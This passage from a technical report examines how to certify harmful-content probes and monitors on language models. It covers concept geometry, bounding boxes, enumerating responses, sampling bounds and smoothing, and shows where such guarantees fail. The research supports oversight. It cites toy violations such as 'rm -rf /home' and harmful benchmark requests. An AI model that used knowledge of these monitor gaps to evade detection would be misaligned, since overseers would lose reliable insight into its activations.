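When the flagged region is bounded, convex over-approximation can fail to certify a model even if no input reaches that region. Suppose the reachable set is the whole unit circle and the monitor flags a ball of radius 0.2 at its centre. Every reachable activation is 0.8 away from the ball. But any convex over-approximation of the circle must contain its convex hull, the full disc, which includes the ball. The verdict is therefore "undecided" however tight the bounds are.

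Splitting the inputs into three pieces solves this if each piece's activations reach only one third of the circle. The hull of each third stays at least 0.5 from the centre, so three proofs, one per piece, certify the claim. Two pieces are not enough, because the hull of a half-circle includes the centre. In d dimensions, the Lusternik–Schnirelmann theorem implies that a full sphere needs at least d + 1 pieces, or 769 for GPT-2 small, which has 768 coordinates.

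If a concept needs more than one region, half-spaces are much easier to verify than balls or boxes, because the proof for each half-space is a separate linear maximisation.

### The shapes that concepts take

Whether this matters in practice depends on how models represent concepts. *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear* (Engels, Michaud and colleagues, 2024) defines when a concept needs several dimensions. A feature is reducible if some rotation and shift splits it into two parts that are statistically independent, such as latitude and longitude, or into two parts that never occur together, such as different breeds of dog. Otherwise, it is irreducible.

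"Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear" reports likely irreducible features in GPT-2 and Mistral 7B, where the days of the week and the months of the year each form a circle in calendar order. Interventions on the activations of Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B also gave evidence that these models use the circles for calendar arithmetic. In the plane of the weekday circle, a half-space can pick out consecutive days, such as the weekend, but it can't pick out Monday, Wednesday and Friday without also flagging another day.

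The circle is probably not continuous, though. Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim (2026), in *Spokes, not a Ring*, looked for inputs whose activations fall between the days. Adding a clock time to a sentence moved the activation by at most 6.3° around the circle, while neighbouring days are 44° to 60° apart. Sentences that expressed uncertainty between two days mostly stayed near the angle of one of them and moved towards the centre. Gupta and colleagues conclude that the days behave more like seven separate states, which suggests flagging a union of small regions.

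Those regions can also be hard to draw. In Gupta and colleagues' 32,799 excerpts from web pages, activations for the same day had a typical spread of 0.65 times the circle's radius. Neighbouring days are only about 0.90 radii apart, so equal balls around the seven centres overlap if they are larger than 0.45 radii. Most of the spread came from the preceding text, which shifts all seven days together. After Gupta and colleagues subtracted this shift, the spread fell to 0.23. But to measure the shift, they had to run the model on every excerpt with each of the seven days, which a deployed probe would not normally do. Other dimensions might separate the days better than this plane does.

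Weekdays are discrete, so continuous quantities could behave differently. In *The Shape of Beliefs*, Sarfati, Bigelow and colleagues (2026) gave Llama-3.2-1B long lists of numbers drawn from a bell curve. After about 100 numbers, the model's predictions for the next number approximately followed the same bell curve. When the mean varied and the standard deviation stayed at 100, the activations lay along a curved line.

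Sarfati and colleagues then moved activations in a straight line from those for a mean of 300 towards those for a mean of 700, both with a standard deviation of 100. At the halfway point, the predictions were much more spread out. The activations for a standard deviation of 100 therefore do not form a convex set, because a convex set would contain the halfway point.

Linear classifiers still distinguished nine means with 87% accuracy at the first layer and 99% at the last. However, such a classifier computes nine scores and picks the highest, so the region for a mean of 500 is where that mean's score exceeds the other eight, which is an intersection of eight half-spaces. As with a flagged box, a verifier has to handle all the faces together. A probe trained to separate a mean of 300 from 350 worked only on nearby pairs of means, so no single direction worked across the whole range.

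In *Geometry of Ordinal Representations in Language Models*, Bassi and Tomar (2026) compared several ordered quantities in three models with about 2.6 to 9 billion parameters. They averaged the activations for each value of a quantity, counted how many dimensions held 90% of the variation among the averages, and tested linear probes on new data. The last column shows the range over the three models.

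| Quantity | Dimensions | Linear probe on new data |
|---|---|---|
| Column in a table | 1 | 98–100% accuracy |
| Indentation of Python code | 2–3 | 94–95% accuracy |
| Row in a table | 1–4 | 75–82% accuracy |
| Depth of nested brackets | 1 | 53–57% accuracy |
| Size of a number | 4–5 | 54–69% of variance explained |

A simple shape doesn't guarantee an accurate probe. The average activations for bracket depth are almost one-dimensional, but the probe scored at least 99% on its training data and only about 50% on new data, where guessing would give about 9%. A certificate has to cover individual activations, which can lie far from their average.

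The most elaborate shape so far is a sphere. In *Sky sphere representation in language models*, Berdnikov and Liokumovich (2026) prompted seven models with 32 to 235 billion parameters to say what lies near a given star or constellation. In six of them, linear regression on the activations recovered the object's position in the sky, with a median error as low as 12° to 21°. The points on a sphere within a given angle of one star form a cap, which a single half-space can cut off. A linear probe could therefore flag "within 20° of Sirius", although the errors are about as large as the cap's radius.

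The regression did much worse on gpt-oss-120b, even though that model, when asked for coordinates, gave them to within 1° for more than 70% of the objects. A linear probe on a model's activations can therefore miss information that the model can report. The sphere was also much weaker when the prompts asked about other properties of the stars, so a region fitted to one kind of prompt may not apply to another.

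### How often linear regions are good enough

There is also evidence that simple regions work for many concepts. *On convex decision regions in deep network representations* (Tětková, Brüsch and colleagues, 2023) found approximately convex regions in models of text, images, audio, human activity and medical images. Fine-tuning generally made them more convex.

*How to Track Your Tangent Space* (Mackey, Rinderspacher et al., 2026) describes an activation as a sum of nearly perpendicular pieces, some of them straight rays from the origin and others curved. In tests on three language models, the linear part carried most of the interpretable content, except on tasks known to involve curved shapes. If this description is right, a half-space can detect a ray-like concept even when other concepts in the same activation are curved.

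Harmfulness seems closer to a ray than to a circle. *The Geometry of Harmfulness in LLMs through Subconcept Probing* (2025) fitted linear probes for 55 kinds of harm and found that their directions mostly lie in a small subspace with one dominant direction. This agrees with Uehara and colleagues' finding that two flat faces were enough for most categories of harm. If an activation is flagged whenever any of the 55 probes fires, certification would take 55 maximisations, or fewer if the dominant direction covers most of the harm.

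Groups of activations can separate cleanly because of something other than the concept being probed. In *Linear Probes Detect Task Format, Not Reasoning Mode* (2026), linear probes separated three kinds of reasoning perfectly, and the groups' convex hulls hardly overlapped, but prompt format explained the whole effect.

Single directions work less well for concepts with many possible values, such as animals or countries. *MAXBENCH* (Appapogu, Behrens and colleagues, 2026) compared ten methods for locating such concepts. The benchmark replaced part of a model's activation with a point sampled from the shape each method proposed, then scored the resulting text from 0 to 2 for how well it expressed the concept, covered its different values, read fluently and followed the prompt. On Gemma-3-1B, the two single-direction methods averaged 0.68 and 1.04, while flat subspaces with several dimensions,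 centred on the concept's average activation, scored 1.54 to 1.59.

For days of the week, a fitted curve steered Gemma-3-27B better than the best flat subspace did, scoring 1.93 against 1.84, but it steered Llama-3.1-8B worse, scoring 1.71 against 1.81. Curved shapes may therefore not be worth the extra difficulty, even for a concept known to be circular. However, a shape that steers a model well could still be a poor detector.

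### Regions drawn around known examples

A region drawn tightly around known examples, which a developer might use instead of a half-space, tends to be far too small in high dimensions. *Learning in High Dimension Always Amounts to Extrapolation* (Balestriero, Pesenti and LeCun, 2021) argues that in datasets with more than about 100 dimensions, a new sample almost never falls inside the convex hull of the existing ones.

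Before the learned gain and offset are applied, layer normalisation places every activation on a sphere, apart from a tiny effect of the constant in the divisor. The convex hull of points on a sphere touches the sphere only at those points, so the hull of 10,000 harmful examples would contain no other normalised activation, harmful or harmless.

Kezins and colleagues studied the converse of the certification problem, using boxes, which are larger than hulls. They tested whether a box around known harmful activations lies wholly inside the flagged set. If it does, the classifier flags every activation in the box.

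They trained three classifiers, based on GPT-2, Llama-3.1-8B and BERT, an older language model from Google. Each ends with a linear score and a sigmoid, so its last step is a linear probe. For a box in which each coordinate hᵢ lies between lᵢ and uᵢ, the lowest possible score is

z_min = Σᵢ min(wᵢlᵢ, wᵢuᵢ) + b,

and the box passes if σ(z_min) is above the threshold τ. This is interval propagation applied to a single weighted sum, and it is exact here because the coordinates of a box vary independently. For example, let w = (2, −1) and b = 0, with h₁ between 1 and 2 and h₂ between 0 and 1. The lowest score is 2 − 1 = 1, and σ(1) is about 0.73. The box passes at a threshold of 0.5 and fails at 0.8.

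Kezins and colleagues built the boxes from 10,000 prompts labeled toxic in the Toxigen dataset. They first rotated the coordinates to line up with the main directions of spread, which makes the boxes tighter. Rotating w the same way leaves all the scores unchanged. They tried one box around all the prompts and separate boxes around clusters of them, each at two thresholds. On all three models, every configuration contained a point that the classifier would miss.

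Kezins and colleagues treat these points as proof of safety holes. For the single boxes, the result follows from running the classifiers on the prompts. The lowest scores among the 10,000 prompts were 0.070 for BERT, 0.002 for GPT-2 and 0.003 for Llama, far below every threshold used. A box that contains all the prompts must fail because it also contains these misses.

A box would probably fail even without them. Suppose the 768 coordinates vary independently, each with a standard deviation of 1, and the weights are all about the same size. Across 10,000 examples, each coordinate ranges about 3.9 standard deviations either side of its mean. At the worst corner of the box, every coordinate is at its least favourable limit at once, which puts the score more than 100 of its own standard deviations below average. No prompt is likely to produce a point like that, and Kezins and colleagues also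 note that nobody can translate such a point back into text.

The boxes still left out much of the concept. In a separate test, Kezins and colleagues fitted them to 9,900 harmful prompts and tried them on 100 new harmful prompts and 100 benign ones. On Llama, a single box contained 23% of the new harmful prompts. Using many boxes raised this to 28% at best, while precision, their measure of how well the boxes exclude benign prompts, fell from 89% to about 64%. On GPT-2, using many boxes lowered the share of new harmful prompts contained from 83% to roughly 61%.

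Kezins and colleagues attribute Llama's low figure to widely dispersed harmful activations. Llama's larger number of dimensions probably explains part of it. In a given coordinate, a new example falls within the range of N earlier ones with probability 1 − 2/(N + 1). If the coordinates are independent and N = 9,900, the probability of staying in range in all of them is 86% for GPT-2 small, which has 768 coordinates, and 44% for Llama, which has 4,096. The estimate for GPT-2 is close to the measured 83%. Llama's measured 23% is well below the estimated 44%, so dispersion may account for the rest.

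They also replaced the boxes with a mixture of Gaussians, which are bell-shaped clouds in many dimensions. A linear score of a Gaussian follows a bell curve, so we can calculate how much of the mixture the classifier flags:

P = Σ_c π_c [1 − Φ((t − w·μ_c − b) / √(wᵀΣ_c w))].

Here component c has weight π_c, mean μ_c and covariance matrix Σ_c. The raw threshold t is equivalent to τ, and Φ(x) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below x. The table compares this modelled coverage with the classifiers' performance on 100 harmful and 100 benign test prompts, calculated from their reported precision and recall.

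| Classifier | Threshold τ | Modelled coverage | Harmful prompts flagged | Benign prompts flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 0.37 | 90% | 85 | 25 |
| GPT-2 | 0.15 | 98% | 100 | 83 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.80 | 80% | 100 | 3 |
| BERT | 0.48 | 55% | 86 | 6 |
| BERT | 0.13 | 100% | 100 | 59 |

The higher threshold for GPT-2 and BERT gives the best balance between misses and false alarms. The lower threshold is the lowest score of any harmful test prompt, so it flags all 100 of them. For Llama, the two thresholds are the same. Lowering BERT's threshold raises its coverage from 55% to 100%, but also raises its false alarms from 6 to 59.

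Modelled coverage poorly predicts how these classifiers perform on the test prompts. Llama has lower coverage than GPT-2 but did much better on the test, and BERT flagged 86 harmful prompts when the mixture model predicted 55. The test prompts may have been easier than the 10,000 used to fit the mixture, or a Gaussian may fit the activations badly.

### Flagging several regions

The simplest way to handle a non-convex concept is to flag a union of regions. The verifier can check each region separately, as it does with the faces of a safe polytope. Each half-space adds a maximisation and another chance of a false alarm. With bounded regions, the verifier may also have to split the inputs many times, as in the example of the ball inside the circle.

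A detailed map of activation space can require very many regions. Shafran, Ronen and colleagues (2026), in *From Directions to Regions*, fitted mixtures of 1,000 to 32,000 Gaussians to activations from Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-2B, using 100 million activations for each mixture. Each Gaussian has a centre and ten directions along which it mainly varies. Broad concepts, such as emotions, typically spanned several neighbouring Gaussians.

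For Llama, the centres and directions of the largest mixture take up about 1.4 billion numbers, compared with 4,097 for a linear probe. A certificate would need only the Gaussians that belong to the flagged concept, but someone has to decide which ones those are. A Gaussian also has no edge, so the developer has to choose a cut-off that turns each one into a bounded ellipsoid. A convex enclosure of the reachable set can then cause false alarms.

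Making each region larger would improve coverage but can make the proofs fail. *NLP Verification* (2024) describes this trade-off for boxes around sentence vectors, similar to those in the safeNLP problems. The boxes that a verifier could handle contained at most 47.67% of newly generated rewordings, and the only regions that contained more had a verification rate of zero.

### Verifying a nonlinear probe

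A nonlinear probe can flag a complicated region with a single score. Oldfield, Torr and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Linear Probes*, add higher powers to a linear probe:

s = w₀ + w·h + Σₖ Σᵣ λₖᵣ(uₖᵣ·h)ᵏ, with k running from 2 to the chosen degree,

where h is the average activation over the prompt and the λ's and u's are learned. In the circle example, the score h₁² with a threshold of 0.883 flags exactly the two concept arcs. On some models and categories of harmful prompts, the extra terms improved accuracy by up to 10% over a linear probe.

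A verifier can treat the probe as additional layers of the network. Each power acts on a single number, u·h, so the verifier can enclose it between straight lines as it does an activation function. This adds looseness, which grows quickly with the degree. If u·h ranges from −3 to 3, the tightest upper line is at 9 for the square and at 81 for the fourth power, although both powers are 0 when u·h is 0. Bounding many such terms separately and adding the results loosens the bound further.

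Oldfield and colleagues also let the probe stop early when the lower-degree terms produce a confident classification. A certificate for this version has to rule out an alarm at every stage where the probe can stop, so a degree-five probe can need five bounds.

The cones that Uehara and colleagues tested are easier to bound. A cone with tip a, axis φ of length 1 and an angle α between its axis and its side flags a point z when

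φ·(z − a) − ‖z − a‖ cos α > 0.

The length ‖z − a‖ is at least v·(z − a) for any vector v of length 1. If α is at most 90°, φ·(z − a) − ‖z − a‖ cos α is therefore at most (φ − v cos α)·(z − a), which is linear in z. The verifier can search for the v that gives the lowest bound, much as α-CROWN searches for slopes. But such a cone is convex and, when α is below 90°, smaller than a half-space, so it can cause the same kind of false alarm as the ball.

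More flexible probes can take much more computation to verify. *Concept Activation Regions* (2022) used a classifier that compares each activation with stored examples, whose influence fades with distance. The classifier stayed accurate when the number of dimensions was similar to the number of examples, a setting where linear classifiers often failed. Those failures may be partly due to overfitting on small samples, so they aren't clear evidence of curved concepts. A verifier would have to bound one exponential of a squared distance for every stored example that the classifier uses.

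### Settling for a probability

A mixture of Gaussians can follow an irregular concept more closely than a box can. Kezins and colleagues defined each mixture's region as the activations whose modelled density was above the 5th percentile. On Llama, these regions included up to 97% of new harmful prompts, while the best set of boxes included 28%.

Fitting the mixture takes a lot of data. A full covariance matrix for Llama's 4,096 coordinates has about 8.4 million separate entries, far more than 10,000 examples can determine accurately. Kezins and colleagues therefore kept only the variance of each coordinate when they calculated Llama's 80% coverage. Ignoring the correlations between coordinates can cause large errors. If two coordinates each have variance 1 and a correlation of 0.9, their sum has variance 3.8 and their difference has variance 0.2, but the simplified matrix gives 2 for both.

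The larger drawback is that a probabilistic guarantee no longer covers every input. At 90% coverage, a tenth of the modelled harmful activations go unflagged. If each harmful prompt independently had a 10% chance of going unflagged, a user who tried 22 of them would have a 90% chance of getting at least one through.

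## Enumerating outputs and bounding probabilities instead

When every available bound on the probe score is vacuous, a developer can settle for a weaker claim. The Gaussian-mixture certificates, for example, bound a probability instead of covering all inputs. Most of the methods below weaken the claim in a similar way, but they run the model instead of enclosing its activations, so depth and layer normalisation don't loosen their bounds.

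| Method | Concerns | Inputs covered | Kind of guarantee |
|---|---|---|---|
| Enumerating likely responses | Outputs | One prompt | Certain bounds on a probability |
| Steered search for harmful responses | Outputs | One prompt | Certain lower bound, statistical upper bound |
| Sampling the probe's score | Activations | Many prompts, typical case | Statistical |
| Sampling the ranges of hidden units | Activations | Neighbourhood of one input, typical case | Statistical |
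| Controllability estimates | Outputs | Many prompts, typical case | Statistical |
| Randomised smoothing | Outputs | Neighbourhood of one input, worst case | Statistical, for an altered classifier |

### Enumerating responses

A language model has no single fixed response to a prompt. At each step it computes a probability for every possible next token, and the software draws one at random. The probability of a whole response is the product of the probabilities of its tokens. *BEAVER*, first released in December 2025, describes how to bound the total probability of all the responses that break a rule. The algorithm builds a tree of possible responses, most probable branches first:

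1. Start with the empty response, which has probability 1. The probability of a violation lies between 0 and 1.
2. Take the most probable unresolved response. If it is unfinished, run the model once and add every possible next token as a new branch.
3. If it is finished, check it against the rule. A violation raises the lower bound by the response's probability, and an acceptable response lowers the upper bound by the same amount.
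4. Stop when no unresolved response has a probability above a chosen tolerance ε, or when the computing budget runs out.

The bounds are correct at every step. An unresolved branch might contain only violations or none, so all of its probability counts towards the upper bound and none of it towards the lower.

In the paper's toy example, a user asks for a command that lists all the files in a directory. The rule forbids the deletion command rm, the permission command chmod and any access to a password file, and ε is 0.08. (The paper bounds the probability of obeying the rule, which is 1 minus the figures here.)

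| Model runs | Newly resolved responses | Probability of a violation |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | None | 0 to 1 |
| 3 | "ls -la" (0.30) and "ls" (0.18) obey | 0 to 0.52 |
| 7 | "echo ~" (0.10) obeys | 0 to 0.42 |
| 8 | "rm -rf /home" (0.09) violates | 0.09 to 0.42 |

The search then stops because every remaining branch has a probability below 0.08. Those branches have a total probability of 0.33, which is the gap between the bounds. No later text can undo an rm or a chmod, so the algorithm can check unfinished responses and count those whole branches (0.12 and 0.05) as violations as soon as the commands appear. This saves three runs and raises the lower bound to 0.17.

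The paper proves that any method that extends one response per run needs at least as many runs to reach the same tolerance. The number of runs is also limited, because probabilities sum to at most 1 and so fewer than 1/ε responses of any given length can have a probability above ε. With ε = 0.001 and at most 32 tokens, the search needs fewer than 32,000 runs, however many responses are possible.

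The first version tested four models with 4 to 70 billion parameters, using at most 100 runs per prompt. On 100 math word problems, it bounded Qwen3-4B's average probability of a correct answer between 34.3% and 35.6%. A later revision tested five models on 300 prompts per task, each combining a benchmark request with instructions designed to make the model misbehave. It classes a prompt as risky if the probability of a violation is certainly above 10%, safe if it is certainly below 10%, and open otherwise. The table gives the number of prompts in each class.

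| Model | Leaked email addresses | Insecure C/C++ code | Toxic text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 153 / 147 / 0 | 103 / 54 / 143 | 54 / 142 / 104 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 145 / 151 / 4 | 117 / 59 / 124 | 281 / 1 / 18 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 162 / 86 / 52 | 120 / 19 / 161 | 262 / 0 / 38 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 157 / 124 / 19 | 97 / 57 / 146 | 93 / 74 / 133 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 151 / 133 / 16 | 155 / 25 / 120 | 279 / 1 / 20 |

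These bounds hold with certainty for models hundreds of times larger than GPT-2 small, and computing them takes about two minutes per prompt for code and toxicity. They rely on automatic checks, so "toxic" means that a particular classifier scored the text at 0.5 or higher.

The paper also compares enumeration with a baseline that draws responses at random and adds up the probabilities of the distinct ones. On toxicity, enumeration certified 7.6 times as many risky prompts with 4.4 times fewer model runs. On code, the factors were only 1.2 and 1.5. Random sampling wastes effort because a repeated response adds nothing to the bounds.

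Enumeration works well when a few responses hold most of the probability, as with a short email address. For Qwen3-4B's code, lowering ε from 0.01 to 0.0001 raised the average number of runs from 219 to 6,126 and still left 99 of the 300 prompts undecided. Refusals are especially hard to certify as safe because they have so many possible wordings that each one has a tiny probability. In a test of a reasoning model, 301 sampled chains of reasoning ended in a decision to refuse a toxic request. The method certified 1 of the 301 answer distributions as safe and 9 as risky, and left the rest undecided. Those bounds covered only the first 32 tokens of the answer after a given chain, whereas current models often generate thousands of tokens.

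The paper treats its 300 prompts as a random sample from a collection of 4,096. Llama-3.3-70B was risky on 155 of the code prompts, so with 95% confidence at least 46% of the prompts in that collection are risky. This bound describes typical prompts in the collection and does not cover the worst prompt a user could write.

### Steering the search towards harm

At a tolerance of 0.001, the search may never reach a violation with a probability of one in a million. Nazeri, Schmuck and colleagues (2026), in *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models*, published in July, look for such rare responses by using the model's activations as a guide. Their direction v is the difference between the average activations on 64 harmful and 64 harmless responses to the prompt, scaled to length 1. Each unfinished response y then gets the score

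f(y) = (b/length(y) + Σₗ cos(v, hₗ(y))) · P(y),

where hₗ(y) is the activation after layer l, P(y) is the response's probability, and b is a constant that favours exploring short responses. The algorithm repeatedly extends the response with the highest score, considering only the K most probable next tokens. When a separate check finds a response harmful, its probability goes into the lower bound. Half the budget goes to completing promising responses with their most probable tokens.

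A poor direction v makes the search less efficient but doesn't invalidate the bound, because v only determines where to search. The upper bound comes from ordinary random samples and holds with 95% confidence. Both bounds apply to a single prompt. The table shows results with a budget of 1,000 generated tokens, a temperature of 1 and K = 10.

| Model | Request | Lower bound | Upper bound |
|---|---|---|---|
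| Phi-4 | Ingredients of an explosive, for peaceful use | 2.3 × 10⁻¹⁴ | 0.264 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | Ingredients of an explosive, for a bomb | 4.3 × 10⁻⁷ | 0.052 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | Tools for breaking into a neighbour's Wi-Fi | 7.9 × 10⁻¹⁰ | 0.092 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | Ways to rob a bank | 1.8 × 10⁻⁸ | 0.102 |

Random sampling alone gave a lower bound of zero in every case. The pairs of bounds still leave the true probability almost completely open. The upper bounds are high because 1,000 tokens cover very few responses; 12 samples, all harmless, give an upper bound of 0.264. The tiny lower bounds are also less informative than they look, because softmax gives every token a probability above zero, so without the limit to K tokens any harmful text has some chance of appearing. The search adds an actual harmful response that uses only fairly likely tokens. In the first three rows, "harmful" meant containing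 one of three listed terms, and some of the responses that counted also warned the user against breaking the law.

*BEAVER* compares methods on 50 prompts per task, with the same budget for each method. On the toxicity prompts for Gemma-3-12B, BEAVER's own method certified 47 as risky, while its reimplementation of the steered search certified 20. A threshold of 10% suits a search that follows probability, so the comparison doesn't show which method is better at finding rare harm.

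### Enumerating responses that trigger a probe

Neither paper bounds the probability that a probe fires, but the enumeration should be adaptable to do so. This inference appears to be untested. The algorithm accepts any fixed rule that a program can check, and "the probe's score reaches t at some position in the response" is such a rule. Later tokens can't change an earlier activation, so once a response triggers the probe, every continuation of it does too, and the algorithm can count the whole branch at once. The model run that produces the next-token probabilities also computes the activations, so the check adds little more than a dot product.

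The program would have to read activations as well as text. It could read a token's activation only after extending that token, since the activation doesn't exist until the model has processed the token. For a probe that averages over the response, the program would have to wait until the response is finished, because later tokens can lower the average.

Enumerating outputs would give guaranteed bounds on how often a probe fires while the model answers one prompt. If the probe reads only the prompt, one run shows whether it fires. Covering many prompts would mean enumerating the prompts themselves, with a probability attached to each, and this soon stops giving useful bounds. For example, a 20-token prompt might have five equally likely tokens at each position, with the probe reading the last position. A partial prompt then has probability 0.0016 after four tokens and 0.0003 after five. If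 the search drops partial prompts with probability below ε = 0.001, it ends after 781 runs without completing a single prompt, and the bounds are still 0 and 1. The shortcut that handles listed substitutions exactly in one attention head isn't available for a whole network.

The steered search could use the probe as its harm check, with w in place of v. It could then find responses that trigger the probe, but a guaranteed lower bound on the probability that the probe fires can only refute the claim that it never fires, not prove it.

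### Sampling the probe's score

For a claim about activations across many prompts, the simplest approach is to draw prompts at random and run the probe. This requires a stated input distribution D, such as a random draw from last month's user prompts. Let p be the probability that the probe flags a prompt from D. If n independent prompts produce no flag, the 95% upper bound on p is the value at which such a clean run would have a 5% chance:

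(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n).

For n = 3,000, this bound is 0.000998, or about 0.1%. If the true rate were any higher, fewer than 5% of such tests would find no violations. The formula doesn't depend on the size of the model or the number of possible prompts, which is about 10⁴⁸¹⁴ for GPT-2.

| Upper bound on p | Clean samples needed, 95% confidence | 99% confidence |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 299 | 459 |
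| 0.1% | 2,995 | 4,603 |
| 0.01% | 29,956 | 46,050 |
| One in a million | About 3.0 million | About 4.6 million |

A bound of 0.1% is compatible with 1,000 flags in every million prompts. The sampling behind it can also miss the rare exceptions that a certificate is meant to rule out. The faulty 10-bit addition checkers described earlier made a median of 5 errors on about 3.1 million inputs. With five errors, 3,000 random samples would have had about a 0.5% chance of including at least one. Someone who searches for a flagged prompt isn't drawing from D, so the bound doesn't limit their chance of finding one.

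The samples must also be independent. If a tester writes 30 rewordings of each of 100 prompts, the 3,000 texts may amount to only 100 independent observations, which would raise the bound to about 3%. Using several probes need not raise the bound. With 55 probes for different kinds of harm, the tester can treat "at least one probe fires" as a single event, and if no probe fires on 3,000 prompts, the bound is again 0.1%.

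The highest sampled score is more informative than a count of flags. *Enumerating Safe Regions in Deep Neural Networks with Provable Probabilistic Guarantees* (Marzari, Corsi and colleagues, 2024) uses a 1942 result by the statistician Samuel Wilks. With confidence 1 − Rⁿ, at least a fraction R of future inputs will score no higher than the highest of n sampled scores. If the highest of 3,000 scores is 1.3, then with 95% confidence, at most about 0.1% of inputs from D score above 1.3. The developer can therefore choose any threshold above 1.3 afterwards without repeating the test.

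Sampling estimates the reachable set from points inside it, whereas an over-approximation encloses the whole set. A guarantee based on sampling therefore needs two probabilities. In the general form given in *pacSTL* (2025), with confidence 1 − β over the choice of samples, the estimated set contains a new outcome with probability at least 1 − ε. Omitting either number can make a result sound much stronger than it is. In a toy example, Marzari, Corsi and colleagues draw two inputs, find both outputs acceptable and conclude that the whole region is safe. By their formula, two samples give only 2% confidence that at least 99% of the region is safe. Their full method splits a region further when its samples disagree, so it can map the parts that are probably safe.

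### Sampled ranges inside a verifier

Sampling can also tighten the ranges that CROWN uses for unstable ReLUs. Marzari, Cicalese and Farinelli (2025), in *Probabilistically Tightened Linear Relaxation-based Perturbation Analysis for Neural Network Verification*, replace these ranges with the smallest and largest values seen on random points near an input. On image classifiers, the method certified input changes up to 3.62 times as large as worst-case methods could, with at least 99% confidence. This guarantee is weaker than a worst-case one because it covers most points in the neighbourhood instead of all of them.

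Wilks's simple formula applies to one end of a range, which is enough for a probe with a single threshold. Marzari, Cicalese and Farinelli apply it to both ends at once, which overstates the confidence. For a two-ended range that covers 99.9% of inputs, 2,995 samples give about 80% confidence instead of 95%, and reaching 95% takes about 4,700.

Requiring all the ranges to hold at once takes many more samples. For a network with 10,000 hidden units, their formula requires about 122 million samples per unit to cover 99.9% of the neighbourhood with 95% confidence. Sampling the probe's final score directly takes 2,995 samples for the same coverage and confidence. They also use extreme value theory, the statistics of maximums and minimums, to estimate how far the true extremes lie beyond the sampled ones. For a single probe, direct sampling seems the better choice if a statement about most inputs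 is enough.

### Controllability estimates

Control theorists ask which states someone can steer a system into. Cheng, Amo Alonso and colleagues (2026), in *GenCtrl*, apply this idea to conversations with language models. They measure some property of the output, such as how formal the text is, and divide its range into N bins. If they draw at least

m = max(N, ln(δ/N) / ln(1 − p))

random conversations, then with confidence 1 − δ they have seen every bin that has a probability of at least p. They recommend using just two bins, safe and unsafe, when a finer division would need too many samples. With N = 2, p = 0.001 and δ = 0.05, this requires 3,688 conversations. It is slightly more than 2,995 because the formula allows for missing either bin.

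A controllable set contains the bins that users can reach from nearly all starting contexts. A certificate would need the flagged region to be unreachable from every context, so the estimate of what users can reach from each context matters more. Both estimates depend on how users write their prompts. When users asked for a level of formality without giving examples, none of three models with 3 to 4 billion parameters was fully controllable within five turns. *Controllable AI* (2026) reports that the controllable set of one of them, Gemma3-4B, covered barely half the range. It describes an area outside that set as certified not reachable. But when the first prompt included five examples, the same model covered the whole range by the fifth turn. Cheng, Amo Alonso and colleagues had also checked by hand that some prompt could produce the extreme values.

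"Not reachable" therefore means an outcome was rare under one way of prompting. The theorem establishes only that an unseen bin probably has probability below p, and according to the paper, the guarantees don't carry over to a different input distribution. The theorem only needs independent samples sorted into a finite number of bins, so it should also work with a probe's verdict in place of formality, though this is again an inference. The tester would need access to the activations, and the result would be essentially the sampling bound above.

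### Randomised smoothing

Randomised smoothing uses random samples to prove a worst-case guarantee. Marzari, Cicalese and Farinelli describe it as adding random noise, usually Gaussian, to a classifier's input and analysing the distribution of its outputs. The guarantee applies to a new, smoothed classifier that takes a majority vote over many noisy copies of the input.

The method needs only the classifier's answers, so in principle it could apply to a probe deep inside a transformer. The following calculation is an inference from the standard theorem for images. Add Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to every embedding entry, and let q be the probability that the probe fires on a noisy copy of a prompt. Moving the embeddings by a total distance r can raise q only so far:

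Φ⁻¹(q after the move) ≤ Φ⁻¹(q before) + r/σ,

where Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the standard normal distribution function. If the probe fires on none of 3,000 noisy copies, q is at most about 0.1% with 95% confidence, and Φ⁻¹(0.001) is −3.09. The majority vote therefore stays unflagged for every change shorter than 3.09σ, including the worst one.

Smoothing requires a lot of noise. To cover swapping one token for another at distance D, σ must be at least D/3.09. In GPT-2 small, whose embeddings have 768 numbers each, this noise moves every token's embedding by about √768 × σ, or 9D, which is nine times as far as the swap itself. Unless the developer trained the model to tolerate this, its activations may no longer carry the concept. Using 3 million clean samples instead of 3,000 lowers the factor only from 9 to about 5.8. The smoothed probe would also need many model runs for each prompt it monitors,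 and the certificate would not apply to the original probe.

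## Checking what a certificate guarantees

Anyone who receives a certificate should begin by writing out the claim in full, because a short summary such as "certified safe against harmful intent" could describe many different claims. A complete statement might read:

> When the model with the weights in file F runs in number format A, every input in X produces an activation h at layer ℓ and position p for which w·h + b is below t. Method M proves this with the upper bound U.

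| Item | What to record | What is unsupported if it is missing or changes |
|---|---|---|
| Weights | A fingerprint (hash) of the exact file | Claims about a fine-tuned, merged or quantised version |
| Number format | Real arithmetic, or the exact format, software, hardware and batch size | Claims about the running model |
| Input set X | The prompt, the text around it, the measure of distance and the radius, or a full list | Claims about other inputs, including the same question after a different system prompt |
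| Layer | Its number, and whether the probe reads before or after normalisation | Claims about any other reading point |
| Positions | Which tokens, and how the probe combines their scores | Claims that no alarm occurs elsewhere in the text |
| Probe | w, b and any rescaling of the activation | Claims about a retrained probe |
| Threshold | t, on the raw score | Claims about any threshold at or below U |
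| Method | The tool, its version and settings, and any estimated terms | The claim to have a proof at all |

The proof still holds if X shrinks or the threshold rises. It also holds if the threshold falls but stays above U.

A small change to the probe may also be manageable without a new proof. If w becomes w′ and b stays the same, the score rises by at most ‖w′ − w‖ times the largest possible length of h. For a probe that reads GPT-2 small after layer normalisation, with gains of 1 and no offsets, that length is about 27.7, so moving w by 0.01 adds at most 0.28 to U. Turning a w of length 1 to a perpendicular direction moves it by 1.41, which could add about 39 to U, so a probe that has turned that far needs a new proof.

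Fine-tuning changes the activations, so the old proof carries over only if someone can show that the score rises by at most some D on every input in X, and that U + D is below t. Running both models on sample prompts gives an estimate of D but not an upper bound.

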